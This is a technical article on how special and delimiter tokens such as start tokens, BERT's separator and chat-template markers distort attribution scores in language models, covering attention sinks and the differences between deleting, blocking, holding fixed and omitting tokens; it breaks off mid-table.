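# Special and Delimiter Tokens in Causal Attribution of Language Model Outputs

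## Tokens, attribution and four ways to exclude a token

Attribution, in the study of language models, is the attempt to identify which parts of a prompt, or which states inside the model, caused a given output. Researchers use it to debug and audit models, and to find where a model stores the facts it learned in training. Oddly, a large share of the attribution score often goes to tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) with no subject matter, such as the marker that opens every text, a full stop, or the tags that a chat program wraps around a question.

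*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) scored the inputs behind a chat model's answers to prompts from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. On average, chat-format tokens received 36% of the attribution, much of it on the opening marker. The question received 25%, words the model had already generated received 29%, and the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a chat) received 10%. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the format tokens mattered more than the question. That is hard to believe but not obviously false, since a chat model can behave quite differently without its format tokens.

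The test prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" names a subject (the Space Needle) and a relation (being in a certain city), and leaves out the object, Seattle. Factual recall means supplying that object from what the model learned in training, with no passage in the prompt to copy it from. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) uses prompts of the same design, such as "The capital of Canada is". In one experiment, Schut and colleagues had to add instructions because the models often described the city instead of naming it, as in "The capital of Canada is beautiful".

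### What the model receives

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token and a rarer word several, so "Needle" may be one token or two. A token's position is its place in the sequence. If each word is one token, the test prompt can reach the model in at least three forms.

| Form | Sequence, in order |
|---|---|
| Plain | The · Space · Needle · is · in · the · city · of |
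| With a start token | *start token* · The · Space · Needle · is · in · the · city · of |
| In a chat template | *start token* · *marker that opens a role header* · user · *marker that closes the header* · *line break* · The · Space · Needle · is · in · the · city · of · *end-of-turn marker* · *marker that opens a role header* · assistant · *marker that closes the header* · *line break* |

The chat form follows *Llama 3.1*, Meta's prompt guide for a family of models with downloadable weights. It surrounds eight words of text with ten formatting tokens, even without a system prompt.

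Most of the additions are special tokens, meaning vocabulary items that the tokenizer or the prompt format adds, not the text's author. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as reserved entries whose meaning is structural, not linguistic. The start token, often written BOS for "beginning of sequence", goes before the whole text. In BERT, Google's 2018 language model, a separator token marks the boundary between two stretches of text. Padding tokens fill up the shorter texts in a batch so that all have the same length. Chat-template tokens mark roles and turns. Their header markers are special tokens, but "user", "assistant" and the line breaks come from the ordinary vocabulary.

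Delimiter tokens are also ordinary tokens. They are the full stops, commas, colons and newlines that separate stretches of text, and the author normally types them. The test prompt has none, but a longer version would have a full stop: "The Space Needle is a tower. It is in the city of". A newline can be a delimiter the author typed, as in a poem, or part of the template, as after a role header, though the vocabulary item may be the same in both cases.

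Whether the input has a start token depends on a software setting. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the tokenizer for Llama 2 includes one "if requested". Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for running models, warns about duplicate tokens. Some tokenizers add start and end tokens automatically even though the chat template already contains them, so a user can end up with two sets, which makes the model perform worse. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), a page of code from a library for inspecting models' internal states, adds the start token by default, even for models trained without one. The code's notes explain that attention heads, the components that move information between positions, tend to use the first position as a resting state. A TransformerLens tutorial adds a start token to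 the input of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and remarks that this often makes the model's behaviour more stable.

So two researchers can type the same eight words and run different experiments. It also helps to distinguish the start token from the first position. In the plain form, "The" is in the first position, and some of the strange behaviour that people attribute to the start token may come from the position rather than the token.

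### What happens inside

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each position as a residual stream, the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. In most models each layer makes two additions.

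state after the layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) stresses, processes every position independently. It therefore cannot carry anything from "Needle" to "of", which only attention can do. An attention head at position *i* gives each position *j* a weight *a*(*i*,*j*), and the weights for a given *i* add up to 1. The head also computes a value vector *v*(*j*) from the state at each position, which holds the content it can copy. It sums the products *a*(*i*,*j*) × *v*(*j*) over all *j*, applies one more linear step, and adds the result to the stream at *i*. Elhage and colleagues emphasise that which positions a head attends to and what it copies from them are separate matters.

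Models that generate text also have a causal mask, which sets the weight to zero for every position later than *i*. The word "of" can therefore draw on "Needle", which comes before it, but not the other way around. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

The label "special token" refers to who added a token, but what the token's internal state can contain depends on its position, because the causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A start token in the first position can attend only to itself, so its state at every layer is the same in a prompt about the Space Needle as in one about Canada, and it contains no information about Seattle. The full stop in "The Space Needle is a tower." comes after the subject, so its state can include information about the tower. In the chat form,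 the probability of the first word of the reply is computed from the state at the last line break, so that state has to contain whatever the model is about to write, even though the token is pure formatting. BERT has no causal mask, so its separator can draw on the whole text in both directions.

### Three questions under one name

The simplest attribution score is the attention weight itself, which measures how much "of" attends to each earlier token. Suppose one head at "of" puts a weight of 0.80 on the start token, 0.15 on "Needle" and 0.05 on the rest. If the start token's value vector has length 0.1 and that of "Needle" has length 2, the start token contributes a vector of length 0.08 to the sum, and "Needle" contributes one of length 0.30 despite its smaller weight. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) makes the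 general point that weights alone overlook the size of the vectors they multiply. Even a score that accounts for vector size describes only one head in one layer, and later layers may not use that head's output.

A different question is how the output responds when the input changes. One can delete a token and compare:

score of token *i* = P(Seattle | full prompt) − P(Seattle | prompt without token *i*)

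Ferrando and colleagues add that if the probability does not change, the token had no influence. That seems too quick, since when two tokens supply the same clue, removing either one may leave the probability unchanged. Gradient methods keep every token in place and measure how fast the output changes when a token's embedding is nudged very slightly. The gradient's length can serve as a score for the token's sensitivity, and multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives an estimate of its importance. But gradients can saturate. Once the model is nearly certain of Seattle, small nudges hardly change the output, even when applied to the token that decided the answer. Integrated Gradients is meant to address this by adding up gradients along a path from an uninformative baseline input to the real one.

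Another method, activation patching, leaves the prompt unchanged and replaces a state inside the model. It copies the state at one layer and position from one run into another and measures how the output changes. Causal tracing, the best-known version for studying factual recall, adds noise to the subject's embeddings so that the model no longer gives the correct answer, then restores one clean state at a time.

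Attribution methods can give different results for the same token. A start token may receive most of a head's attention but score exactly zero in causal tracing. It comes before the subject, so the noise added to the subject never reaches it, and restoring its state changes nothing. Both results are correct, because the attention weight measures where a head attends, while the tracing score measures where information about the subject has gone.

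*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, reports that different attribution methods can produce substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some methods barely react to changes in the model's parameters. It treats input attribution as useful for a first look but insufficient for explaining the computation. That is fair, though deleting a token is as much a causal intervention as patching a state. Deletion shows that the token mattered, but not how it affected the output. Patching shows some of how, but Barez and colleagues concede that it may capture one pathway and miss others that do the same job.

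### What a large score can mean

When a token without subject matter gets a large score, one possible explanation is that its state contains information the answer depends on, as the full stop's state might. Another is that the token gives attention heads somewhere to attend when they have nothing useful to copy. A head's weights must add up to 1, so it has to attend somewhere, and attending to a position with a short value vector adds little to its output. A token with this role can be essential to the model even if it has nothing to do with Seattle. Positions that receive a large share of attention regardless of the text are called attention sinks.

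The remaining explanation lies in the method. Every input score compares the real prompt with some alternative, such as a shorter prompt or a baseline of blank embeddings. If the model was not trained on that kind of alternative, a large score may mostly reflect how badly the model handles it.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and the score alone cannot distinguish them. They also require different treatment. A researcher who drops a token because it "has no content" assumes that its state has no content either.

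### Four ways to exclude a token

"We excluded special tokens" can describe four different procedures. Here they are for the start token in the test prompt.

| Procedure | What the researcher does | What stays unchanged in the model's run |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removes the start token before the model runs | The eight words and their order |
| Attention blocking | Leaves it in the prompt but stops other positions from attending to it | All tokens, all positions, and the start token's own states |
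| Holding fixed | Keeps it at its real value in every run, and never perturbs or scores it | The whole original run, including the start token's effect on other positions |
| Omission | Computes its score and leaves it out of the report | The whole run and every score in it |

Deletion is the most drastic of the four methods. Without the start token, every word moves up one place, so the experiment also measures the effect of putting "The" first. Deletion can do more damage in a chat prompt. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) tested attribution scores by deleting and inserting parts of prompts, and had to append the assistant header for Llama because the model might not answer in the expected format without it. Mistral models did not need this. Hugging Face likewise warns that a model without the header may continue the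 user's message instead of replying. If the probability of "Seattle" collapses after such a deletion, the model may still be able to say where the Space Needle is when the header is present.

Attention blocking keeps the positions in order but distorts the head's output. In the head with weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the usual method blocks the start token and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, which raises the weight on "Needle" from 0.15 to 0.75. Its contribution grows fivefold, from 0.30 to 1.50, which may be far outside the range that later layers normally receive. If the start token's weight is instead set to zero without rescaling, the head's weights add up to only 0.20. Blocking is routine for padding tokens, and the TransformerLens code does it so that no position attends to them. It doesn't cause this problem there because the model is supposed to ignore padding in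 normal use as well. A block that starts halfway up the layers doesn't remove information that other positions have already copied from the blocked token.

Holding a token fixed keeps it unchanged in the input while the researcher varies something else. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* did this with the words that the model had already generated. Its method multiplies each token's gradients by the difference between the token's baseline and its real embedding. The researchers set the two equal for the generated words, so the difference and the score were both zero. This also changed the path from baseline to real input for all the other tokens. The new ranking of the prompt tokens had a correlation of only 0.63 with the earlier one, and about half of the top five changed. Causal tracing also holds tokens fixed, since it adds noise only to the subject's embeddings.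 However, it fixes only the input embeddings of the other tokens. The states at "is" and "of" still change in the noisy run because both words attend to the damaged subject.

Omission changes only the reported scores. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) leaves a list of "skip tokens", such as punctuation and formatting markers, out of its attribution scores to reduce noise. This is reasonable if those tokens are noise, but it would hide the finding if the model had stored the answer at a full stop. Rescaling the remaining scores makes the omission harder to notice. Leaving the chat-format tokens out of the Natural Questions figures and rescaling the rest to 100% raises the question's share from 25% to 39% and the generated words' share from 29% to 45%, although the model's computation is unchanged. Without rescaling, the published shares add up to 64%, so a reader can see that something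 is missing.

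## The separator token in BERT's attention maps

Researchers first measured this problem in BERT, in 2019. Attention maps, which plot how much weight each token puts on every other token, were then a popular way to study language models. In BERT's maps, a large share of the weight went to a separator token, which has no subject matter. BERT is now a historical case, but the explanation researchers proposed for its separator is still a leading one for similar tokens in newer models. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, treats the separator as an early example of an attention sink.

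### What the two special tokens do

BERT does not generate text. It converts a text into vectors, one per token, which a small added layer can use to decide, for instance, whether one sentence follows from another. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, describe two special tokens in its input. The classification token, or CLS, is in the first position of every input, and its final state serves as a summary when the task is to classify the whole input. The separator token, or SEP, comes after each stretch of text. A longer version of the Space Needle prompt would look like this:

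*CLS* · The · Space · Needle · is · a · tower · . · *SEP* · It · is · in · the · city · of · *mask token* · . · *SEP*

The mask token comes from BERT's training. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a mask token, and trained the model to recover the originals. A model that predicts the next word needs a causal mask, because otherwise it could attend to that word and copy it. The word BERT must predict is usually missing from the input, so each position can attend to both sides.

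BERT also learned to judge whether the second stretch of text followed the first in the source or came from elsewhere. The separator marks the boundary for this task, but Devlin and colleagues added a learned vector to every token's embedding to indicate which stretch the token belongs to. So the model can determine a token's stretch without attending to the separator.

### Half of the attention

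In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT-base (12 layers of 12 heads) on 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia. Each segment contained two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens, with no words masked. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the separators. A full-length segment has two separators among its 128 tokens, so an even spread would give them about 1.6%.

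In other layers, heads often attended to other tokens without subject matter, to CLS in the early layers and to full stops and commas in the last. A second version of BERT, trained on lower-case text, showed a similar pattern, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Clark and colleagues point out that CLS and SEP are present in every input and never masked, and that full stops and commas are the most common tokens after "the", so heads can nearly always attend to them.

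Clark and colleagues doubted one possible explanation, that the separator collects a summary of its segment for other heads to use. A separator doing this should attend broadly to the text, but more than 90% of its attention goes to the two separators.

"What Does BERT Look At?" (Clark et al., 2019) proposed that attention to SEP is a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. One example is head 10 in layer 8, which links direct objects to their verbs and picks the right verb 86.8% of the time. In "The tourists photographed the tower", "tower" has a verb to attend to, but "the" does not. Words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator in this head, seemingly because its function does not apply to them.

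To test the idea, Clark and colleagues measured how strongly BERT's error in predicting masked words responded to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, its gradients become very small. The reason could be either of two things, as the formula for one head shows:

gradient for the weight on token *j* = (gradient for the head's output) · *v*(*j*)

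The dot product is small if the value vector *v*(*j*) is short, or if it points in a direction that has little effect on the later layers. The test does not distinguish between these two cases.

### Weight times vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, looked at the vectors directly, using BERT-base and Wikipedia data that Clark's group had released. They rewrote a head's output at position *i* as a sum with one term for each token:

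output(*i*) = Σ *a*(*i*,*j*) × *f*(*x*(*j*)), where *f*(*x*) = (*x* *W*ᵥ + *b*ᵥ) *W*ₒ

Here *x*(*j*) is the state at position *j*, and *f* combines the head's two linear steps, which compute the value vector and map it into the residual stream. The rewriting is exact. A token's contribution is the length of its term, which equals its attention weight times the length of its transformed vector, *f*(*x*(*j*)).

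This is the calculation from the earlier example, where the start token had most of a head's weight but contributed less than "Needle" because its vector was so short. In one head in layer 2 of BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found transformed vectors ranging in length from 0.96 to 12.66.

When they replaced weights with contributions, the prominence of SEP, CLS and punctuation largely disappeared. They also computed the rank correlation between weight and vector length, where −1 would mean that a larger weight always goes with a shorter vector. It was −0.69 for SEP, −0.34 for CLS, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. The cancellation is therefore strong for the separator and much looser for punctuation. (The paper's appendix describes the second quantity as the length after multiplication by the weight. The main text's description fits better with the averages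 for individual heads, where large weights on SEP go with short vectors.)

Separators may have short vectors more because they are common tokens than because they are separators. Across the vocabulary, Kobayashi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector, so rarer words had longer vectors. Attention weight was almost unrelated to frequency (0.06). The full stop is the second most common token in BERT's training data, and SEP is the 28th.

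They also tested the measure on a German-to-English translation system, using sentences in which human annotators had marked which German word corresponds to which English one. In the best layer, using contributions instead of weights reduced the error in recovering these pairs from 29.8% to 25.0%. The weights did worse partly because an end-of-sentence token received heavy weight but had short vectors. Matching human word pairs isn't the same as measuring causes, but it does check the measure against data from outside the model, which is done for few attribution scores.

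Kobayashi and colleagues take their results as support for the no-op reading, and the case is good in most heads. The results also weaken one of the arguments that Clark's group used to reach that reading. If the separators' vectors are short, the 90% of its attention that a separator puts on separators may add little to its state, and the remaining 10% could add more. A separator might therefore collect information from the text, but most heads copy little of that information out of it because its vectors are short.

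### The rest of the layer

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reached a similar result by a different method. Value vectors in BERT-base have 64 dimensions, so when the input has more than 64 tokens, some changes to a head's attention weights cancel out and leave its output unchanged. The paper subtracts the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output and calls the remainder "effective attention", which no longer peaks at the separator in the middle layers.

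The result seems to carry over to BERT models fine-tuned on particular tasks. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) found that in the last layer of such models, CLS attends most to SEP on most tasks. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) found that under effective attention, SEP loses its dominance in all tasks but one. But effective attention equals ordinary attention on inputs of fewer than 64 tokens, so it would change nothing in the Space Needle example, no matter how short the separator's vector was.

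A head's output is also only part of the position's new state. The residual connection adds it to the old state, and layer normalisation then rescales the sum. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) extended the decomposition to both steps and measured how much of the result came from other positions rather than the position's own earlier state.

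| What the measure includes | Average share from other positions, BERT-base |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% |
| The same, with the residual connection | 22.3% |
| The same, with layer normalisation as well | 18.8% |

This is a large revision, because the attention maps suggest that each layer rebuilds a token's state almost entirely from other tokens, when most of the state carries over. The separator's contribution is a small part of an update that is itself fairly small. *GlobEnc* (2022) also included the second layer normalisation, at the end of the layer, and found that the two normalisations counteract each other, so an analysis that stops after the first can mislead. None of these revisions changed the finding that a large attention weight alone does not establish a large contribution.

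### Whether BERT could do without it

Leaving the separator out of an attention analysis does not show what BERT would do without it. Many studies of attention left out special tokens, and *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) warned that conclusions from the remaining word-to-word attention are not warranted if the special tokens matter when the model runs. Clark's group also ignored CLS and SEP when they scored heads for grammar, though they report that this made little difference for most heads. Ignoring these tokens was reasonable for finding out which verb a head links to an object.

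As with the start token earlier, blocking the separator would inflate the other tokens' contributions, because the weights must add up to 1. Let *s* be the total weight on the separators, and suppose for simplicity that they share one transformed vector. If a researcher blocks attention to them and rescales the other weights, the head's output becomes:

new output = (old output − *s* × *f*(SEP)) / (1 − *s*)

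If *f*(SEP) is close to zero, the new output is roughly the old one divided by 1 − *s*. It points in the same direction but is twice as long when *s* is 0.5 and ten times as long when *s* is 0.9. So a token that contributes almost nothing to the sum can still keep the head's output small. Removing it would make the head produce a strong update based on words it had barely attended to.

None of the measurements above captures this effect. A contribution describes only the sum that the head actually computed. Clark's gradient measures the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed, which cannot happen in a real head. The decomposition with layer normalisation divides every term by the spread of the whole sum, and that spread would change if the separator were removed.

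Bai, Sun and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Does RoBERTa Perform Better than BERT in Continual Learning*, trained BERT with and without attention to a set of common sink tokens. They used 3,000 examples of MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was 69.2% with that attention and 61.8% without it. On SNLI, a similar task with different data, the normally trained model scored 59.4%, but only 46.4% when the attention was blocked at test time. The model both trained and tested without the attention scored 50.9%, with a wide spread between runs. This hints that only part of the drop comes from the mismatch between training and testing. The experiment shows that blocking tokens of this kind can lower accuracy, but it does not isolate the separator, because the blocked set included all the special tokens, the full stop and the second token of the input.

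Other evidence suggests that removing these tokens does less harm. *Random-LTD* (2022) saves computation during training by having randomly chosen tokens skip layers. When the researchers trained BERT this way, keeping CLS and SEP in every layer brought no benefit over treating them like any other token. But that model had learned from the start to cope with missing tokens, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of blocking them in a finished BERT. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies newer models that also attend in both directions and generate text by filling in masks over several steps. Masking their strongest sinks caused only minor losses, whereas removing sinks can severely damage models that generate text from left to right. The effect of removal therefore has to be measured for each kind of model.

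The best support for the no-op reading comes from giving heads another way to do nothing. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) studied the extreme values in BERT's internal states, which make the model hard to compress. In two late layers, more than 97% of these values occurred at separators, full stops and commas. They argue that softmax, the function that turns a head's raw scores into weights, causes the extreme values. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a head needs a huge gap between raw scores to put nearly all its weight on SEP, and training produces extreme values that create this gap.

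Bondarenko and colleagues' remedy was to stretch the attention weights slightly and clip them at zero. In one version, any weight below about 0.03 became exactly zero, so a head that spread its attention evenly over 128 tokens would output nothing. When they trained BERT from scratch with this change, the largest internal values fell from about 735 to 20, and the model became slightly better at predicting masked words. This is what one would expect if the extreme values had existed to help heads do nothing. It also means the separator's role depends on the design of the attention mechanism, and BERT might have relied on the separator much less with a different design.

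## The start token as an attention sink

Many heads in BERT put most of their attention weight on a separator when they have nothing useful to copy. In models that generate text from left to right, heads do much the same with the first position, which usually holds the start token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Meta's Llama 3.1 models, the start token receives an average weight above 0.8 from 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model.

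The name "attention sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which dealt with saving memory on long texts by storing only the most recent tokens. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), predictions became far worse once the first few tokens were no longer stored, and always keeping four of them solved the problem. The opening tokens of a long text usually have little to do with its next word, so the model probably needed them for something other than their content.

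### How the sink forms

A head compares a query vector, computed from the state at position *i*, with a key vector from each position *j* that it can attend to. Their dot product, suitably scaled, is a raw score *s*(*i*,*j*), and softmax turns the scores into weights:

*a*(*i*,*j*) = exp(*s*(*i*,*j*)) / Σ exp(*s*(*i*,*k*)), summed over all positions *k* up to *i*

Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. If every score drops by 10, the weights stay the same, so a head cannot output nothing by giving every token a low score.

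The first position works well as an attention sink because every later position can attend to it. It is also easy to distinguish from the others, since it is the only position that attends to no other tokens, as Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*.

Every other position averages the value vectors of several tokens. These vectors partly cancel, so the average tends to be shorter. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, describe this with a simplified model in which all value vectors have length 1 and the same cosine similarity *α* to a common direction. If the attention weights are *p*, the expected squared length of the average is:

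*α*² + (1 − *α*²) × Σ *p*²

At the first position the only weight is 1, so the result is 1. With *α* = 0.5 and the weight spread evenly over four tokens, the result is about 0.44. Peng and colleagues measured the real lengths in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, without a start token, and found 0.87 at the first position, 0.73 at the fifth and 0.59 at the 65th.

This difference is modest, but the MLPs amplify it. Within two layers, the state at the first position has massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions. The state also points in nearly the same direction whatever token is there.

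An experiment by Gu and colleagues fits this account. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads had a sink at the first position on natural text and 91% had one on random tokens, but 0% had one when the input was a single repeated token. The average of identical vectors is the same vector, so every position resembles the first and attention spreads over all of them. GPT-2 XL, which adds a learned vector for each position to the embeddings, still had a sink in 62% of its heads on repeated tokens.

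The start token's state has very large values but contributes little. The model normalises each state before the attention step, which removes its overall size and leaves its direction. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) reports that the key matrix then separates this direction from those of ordinary tokens, queries align with it, and the value matrix maps it to almost zero. Gu and colleagues found the same combination in Llama 3 8B, where the first token's state was much longer than other states but its keys and values were much shorter. The first token still gets high attention scores because the angle between its key and most queries is small.

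Experiments also support the softmax part of the explanation. Gu and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with sigmoid attention, which weights each token separately and does not force the weights to add up to 1. No sinks appeared. With ordinary softmax, their small default model developed a sink between 1,000 and 2,000 steps into training.

### The position matters more than the token in GPT-2

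*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) separates the effect of the start token from the effect of the first position in the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters).

GPT-2 adds a fixed, learned bias *b* to each head's query. Leaving aside a similar bias on the keys, the raw score then has two parts:

*s*(*i*,*j*) = (part of the query that depends on *i*) · *k*(*j*) + *b* · *k*(*j*)

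The second part is the same for every *i*, so it makes all positions attend more, or less, to position *j*. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that this part is unusually large when *j* is the first position. The first MLP turns that position's learned vector into one with very large values in three dimensions, and the key matrices and query biases weight those dimensions heavily.

They tested this on 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, from ordinary sentences, mathematics problems and code. In the unmodified model, tokens in the second half of an input gave the first position an average weight of 0.563 in the layers studied. The table shows how much of this weight remained after each change.

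| Change to GPT-2 | Share of the original attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| Replace the first position's learned vector with the second's | 3.0% |
| Set the start token's embedding to zero | 99.7% |
| Swap the first two positions' signals as the first MLP has transformed them | 6.2% |
| Swap the untransformed position vectors at the same point | 99.0% |
| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 44.7% |
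| Skip all MLPs | 50.3% |
| Set three key-matrix columns to zero, at the massive activations | 65.2% |
| Set three random key-matrix columns to zero | 100.0% |

In GPT-2, then, the sink comes from the position and hardly depends on the token. Deleting the start token from a prompt should therefore make the first word of the text the sink. In the Space Needle prompt, "The" would then have an inexplicably high attention weight.

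The account is incomplete, since almost half of the attention remains even without the query bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues also measured only where heads attend, and they say they have not explained what the sink is for.

### Other models build the sink differently

Ran-Milo and colleagues cite models that form sinks without a query bias, without MLPs or without any positional encoding, so none of these GPT-2 components is necessary for a sink. They conclude that different architectures form sinks through different circuits, so a method that removes the sink from one model may have no effect on another.

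Peng's two-layer account is an example. In both GPT-2 and Llama, MLPs amplify a signal that marks the first position. GPT-2 gets this signal from a learned position vector, but Llama adds no such vector to its embeddings, so it must get the signal from the first position attending only to itself. The two accounts are compatible as long as neither is taken to cover every model.

How a model was trained also matters. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters with and without a start token fixed in the first position, then tested each model with and without that token. Peng and colleagues ran similar tests on models that had already been trained. The sink rate below is the share of heads whose average weight on the first position exceeds 0.3. Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better.

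| Model | Sink rate with start token | Sink rate without | Loss with | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.69% | 89.40% | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 87.45% | 1.87% | 2.44 | 2.39 |
| Small model, no fixed start token in training | 65.10% | 65.15% | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| Small model, fixed start token in training | 90.84% | 0.05% | 2.69 | 7.56 |

Removing the start token from Llama weakens the sink only in the first two layers. From the third layer onwards, the sink rate is 95.39% with the token and 95.35% without it, because the sink forms again on whatever token is now first.

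Mistral's sink at the first position nearly disappears. Peng and colleagues attribute this to training with a sliding window, which prevents later tokens from attending back to the start. In their account, the model therefore learned to depend on the start token's own embedding. This explanation is plausible, but comparing finished models does not isolate the cause. The sink rate also measures only the first position, so some heads may have started using another token as a sink.

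The effect is largest in the last row. A loss of 2.69 corresponds to choosing among about 15 equally likely next tokens, and a loss of 7.56 to about 1,900. If a researcher deleted the start token from this model and the probability of "Seattle" fell sharply, the result would provide almost no evidence about how the model recalls facts. This matters because some fact-tracing experiments run models without a start token.

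Blocking attention can also create a sink. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment in which Li and colleagues (2026) turned a token in the middle of a text into a sink just by stopping it from attending to anything before it. A researcher who isolates "Needle" this way to see what it contributes alone may give it a role it never had in the original run.

### What the sink does for the model

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent "over-mixing". Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and over many layers and long texts this can make the tokens' states too similar to tell apart. They derive an upper bound on how strongly a small change to one token can affect another token's final state. The bound is a sum over all paths between the two tokens through the layers, with each path contributing a product of attention weights. When heads put most of their weight on the start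 token, less is left for the paths between ordinary tokens.

To test this, they took a short biography of Shakespeare and changed "the greatest writer" to "the best writer", which keeps the token count the same. They ran both versions through Google's Gemma 7B and measured how much the model's states differed at each position and layer. The change had a limited effect with the start token in place but spread much further without it. Removing the start token also made the attention maps of the heads they plotted much smoother.

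The result supports the theory, but I would not put too much weight on it alone.

This evidence rests on one pair of texts. Removing the start token may also give Gemma a kind of input that was rare in its training, as with the small model whose loss rose to 7.56, and that could cause some of the extra spreading. The training runs are better evidence. Small models trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had progressively more, at similar levels of loss. The theory predicts this because longer texts involve more mixing.

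One head in Gemma's first layer illustrates how a sink works. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. In "the tower's height", if the tokenizer splits off the apostrophe, the head would attend to the apostrophe at "s" and to the start token at "height". Barbero and colleagues compare this to an if-else statement. Of the value vectors they plotted, the apostrophe's was the longest and the start token's was the shortest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe. Otherwise it makes almost no update, which they call an "approximate no-op".

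The sink's value vector may also affect a head's output. *Contribution Weights* (2026) proposes that it cancels a kind of noise. A head gives small weights to many irrelevant tokens, and their value vectors add up to an unwanted contribution in a common direction. The sink's vector can point away from that direction and offset the contribution. When the researchers set the sink's value vector to zero, head outputs that had been close to zero moved towards the common direction.

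### A large effect without any information

Blocking a sink inflates the other tokens' contributions, as with BERT's separator. An invented example compares this with removing only the sink's own contribution. Suppose a head at the end of the Space Needle prompt puts weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 on the start token, the subject and one other token. To keep things simple, let each value be a single number: 0.05 for the start token, 1.0 for the subject and 0.4 for the other token. The head's output is:

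0.80 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.21

Setting the start token's value to zero removes its contribution of 0.04 and leaves the weights alone:

0.80 × 0 + 0.15 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.17

Blocking attention to the start position has a very different effect, because rescaling raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25:

0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.85

The output falls by about a fifth in one case and quadruples in the other. The start token contains no information about the Space Needle, yet it has a large causal effect because the attention weight it takes up keeps the subject's contribution small. A high attribution score for the start token may therefore correctly reflect that the output depends on it, but does not mean that the token helps identify Seattle.

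The start token's value vector is the same in every prompt, but the attention weight on it varies. In Gemma's apostrophe head, a high weight on the start token means that the previous token is not an apostrophe. A score assigned to the start token can reflect this information, which comes from the attending position.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, measured the same contrast in models that process images. For sinks with very short value vectors, setting the value to zero barely changed the final states, while removing attention to the sink was much more disruptive. They also found a second kind of sink, which they call "broadcast", with value vectors of ordinary length. Broadcast sinks add a similar vector to many positions, and setting their values to zero changed the final states substantially. The two kinds can't be told apart from an attention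 map. Because image models have no causal mask, the proportions of the two kinds may be quite different in language models.

### Replacing the sink with a constant

If the start token contributes no information about the prompt, a fixed vector should be able to replace its contribution. 大橋, 木谷 and colleagues (2026) tested this on five language models in *注意機構における Attention Sink のバイアス項的解釈*, a Japanese paper on whether sinks act as bias terms.

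In most layers, the first token's measured contribution to the other positions was 0.2 to 0.5 times as long as the combined contribution of all other tokens in a 512-token input. So a short value vector can still make a noticeable contribution when nearly every head gives it a large weight. The contribution was also stable, with more than 80% of it along a single direction in many layers.

They then averaged the contribution in each layer over a set of texts and used that average in place of the real contribution on new texts. For comparison, they also removed the contribution without replacing it. Neither change alters the attention weights, so the removal corresponds to the 0.17 case above, not the 0.85 case. The table gives the rise in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token.

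| Model | Original perplexity | Rise with a constant | Rise with removal |
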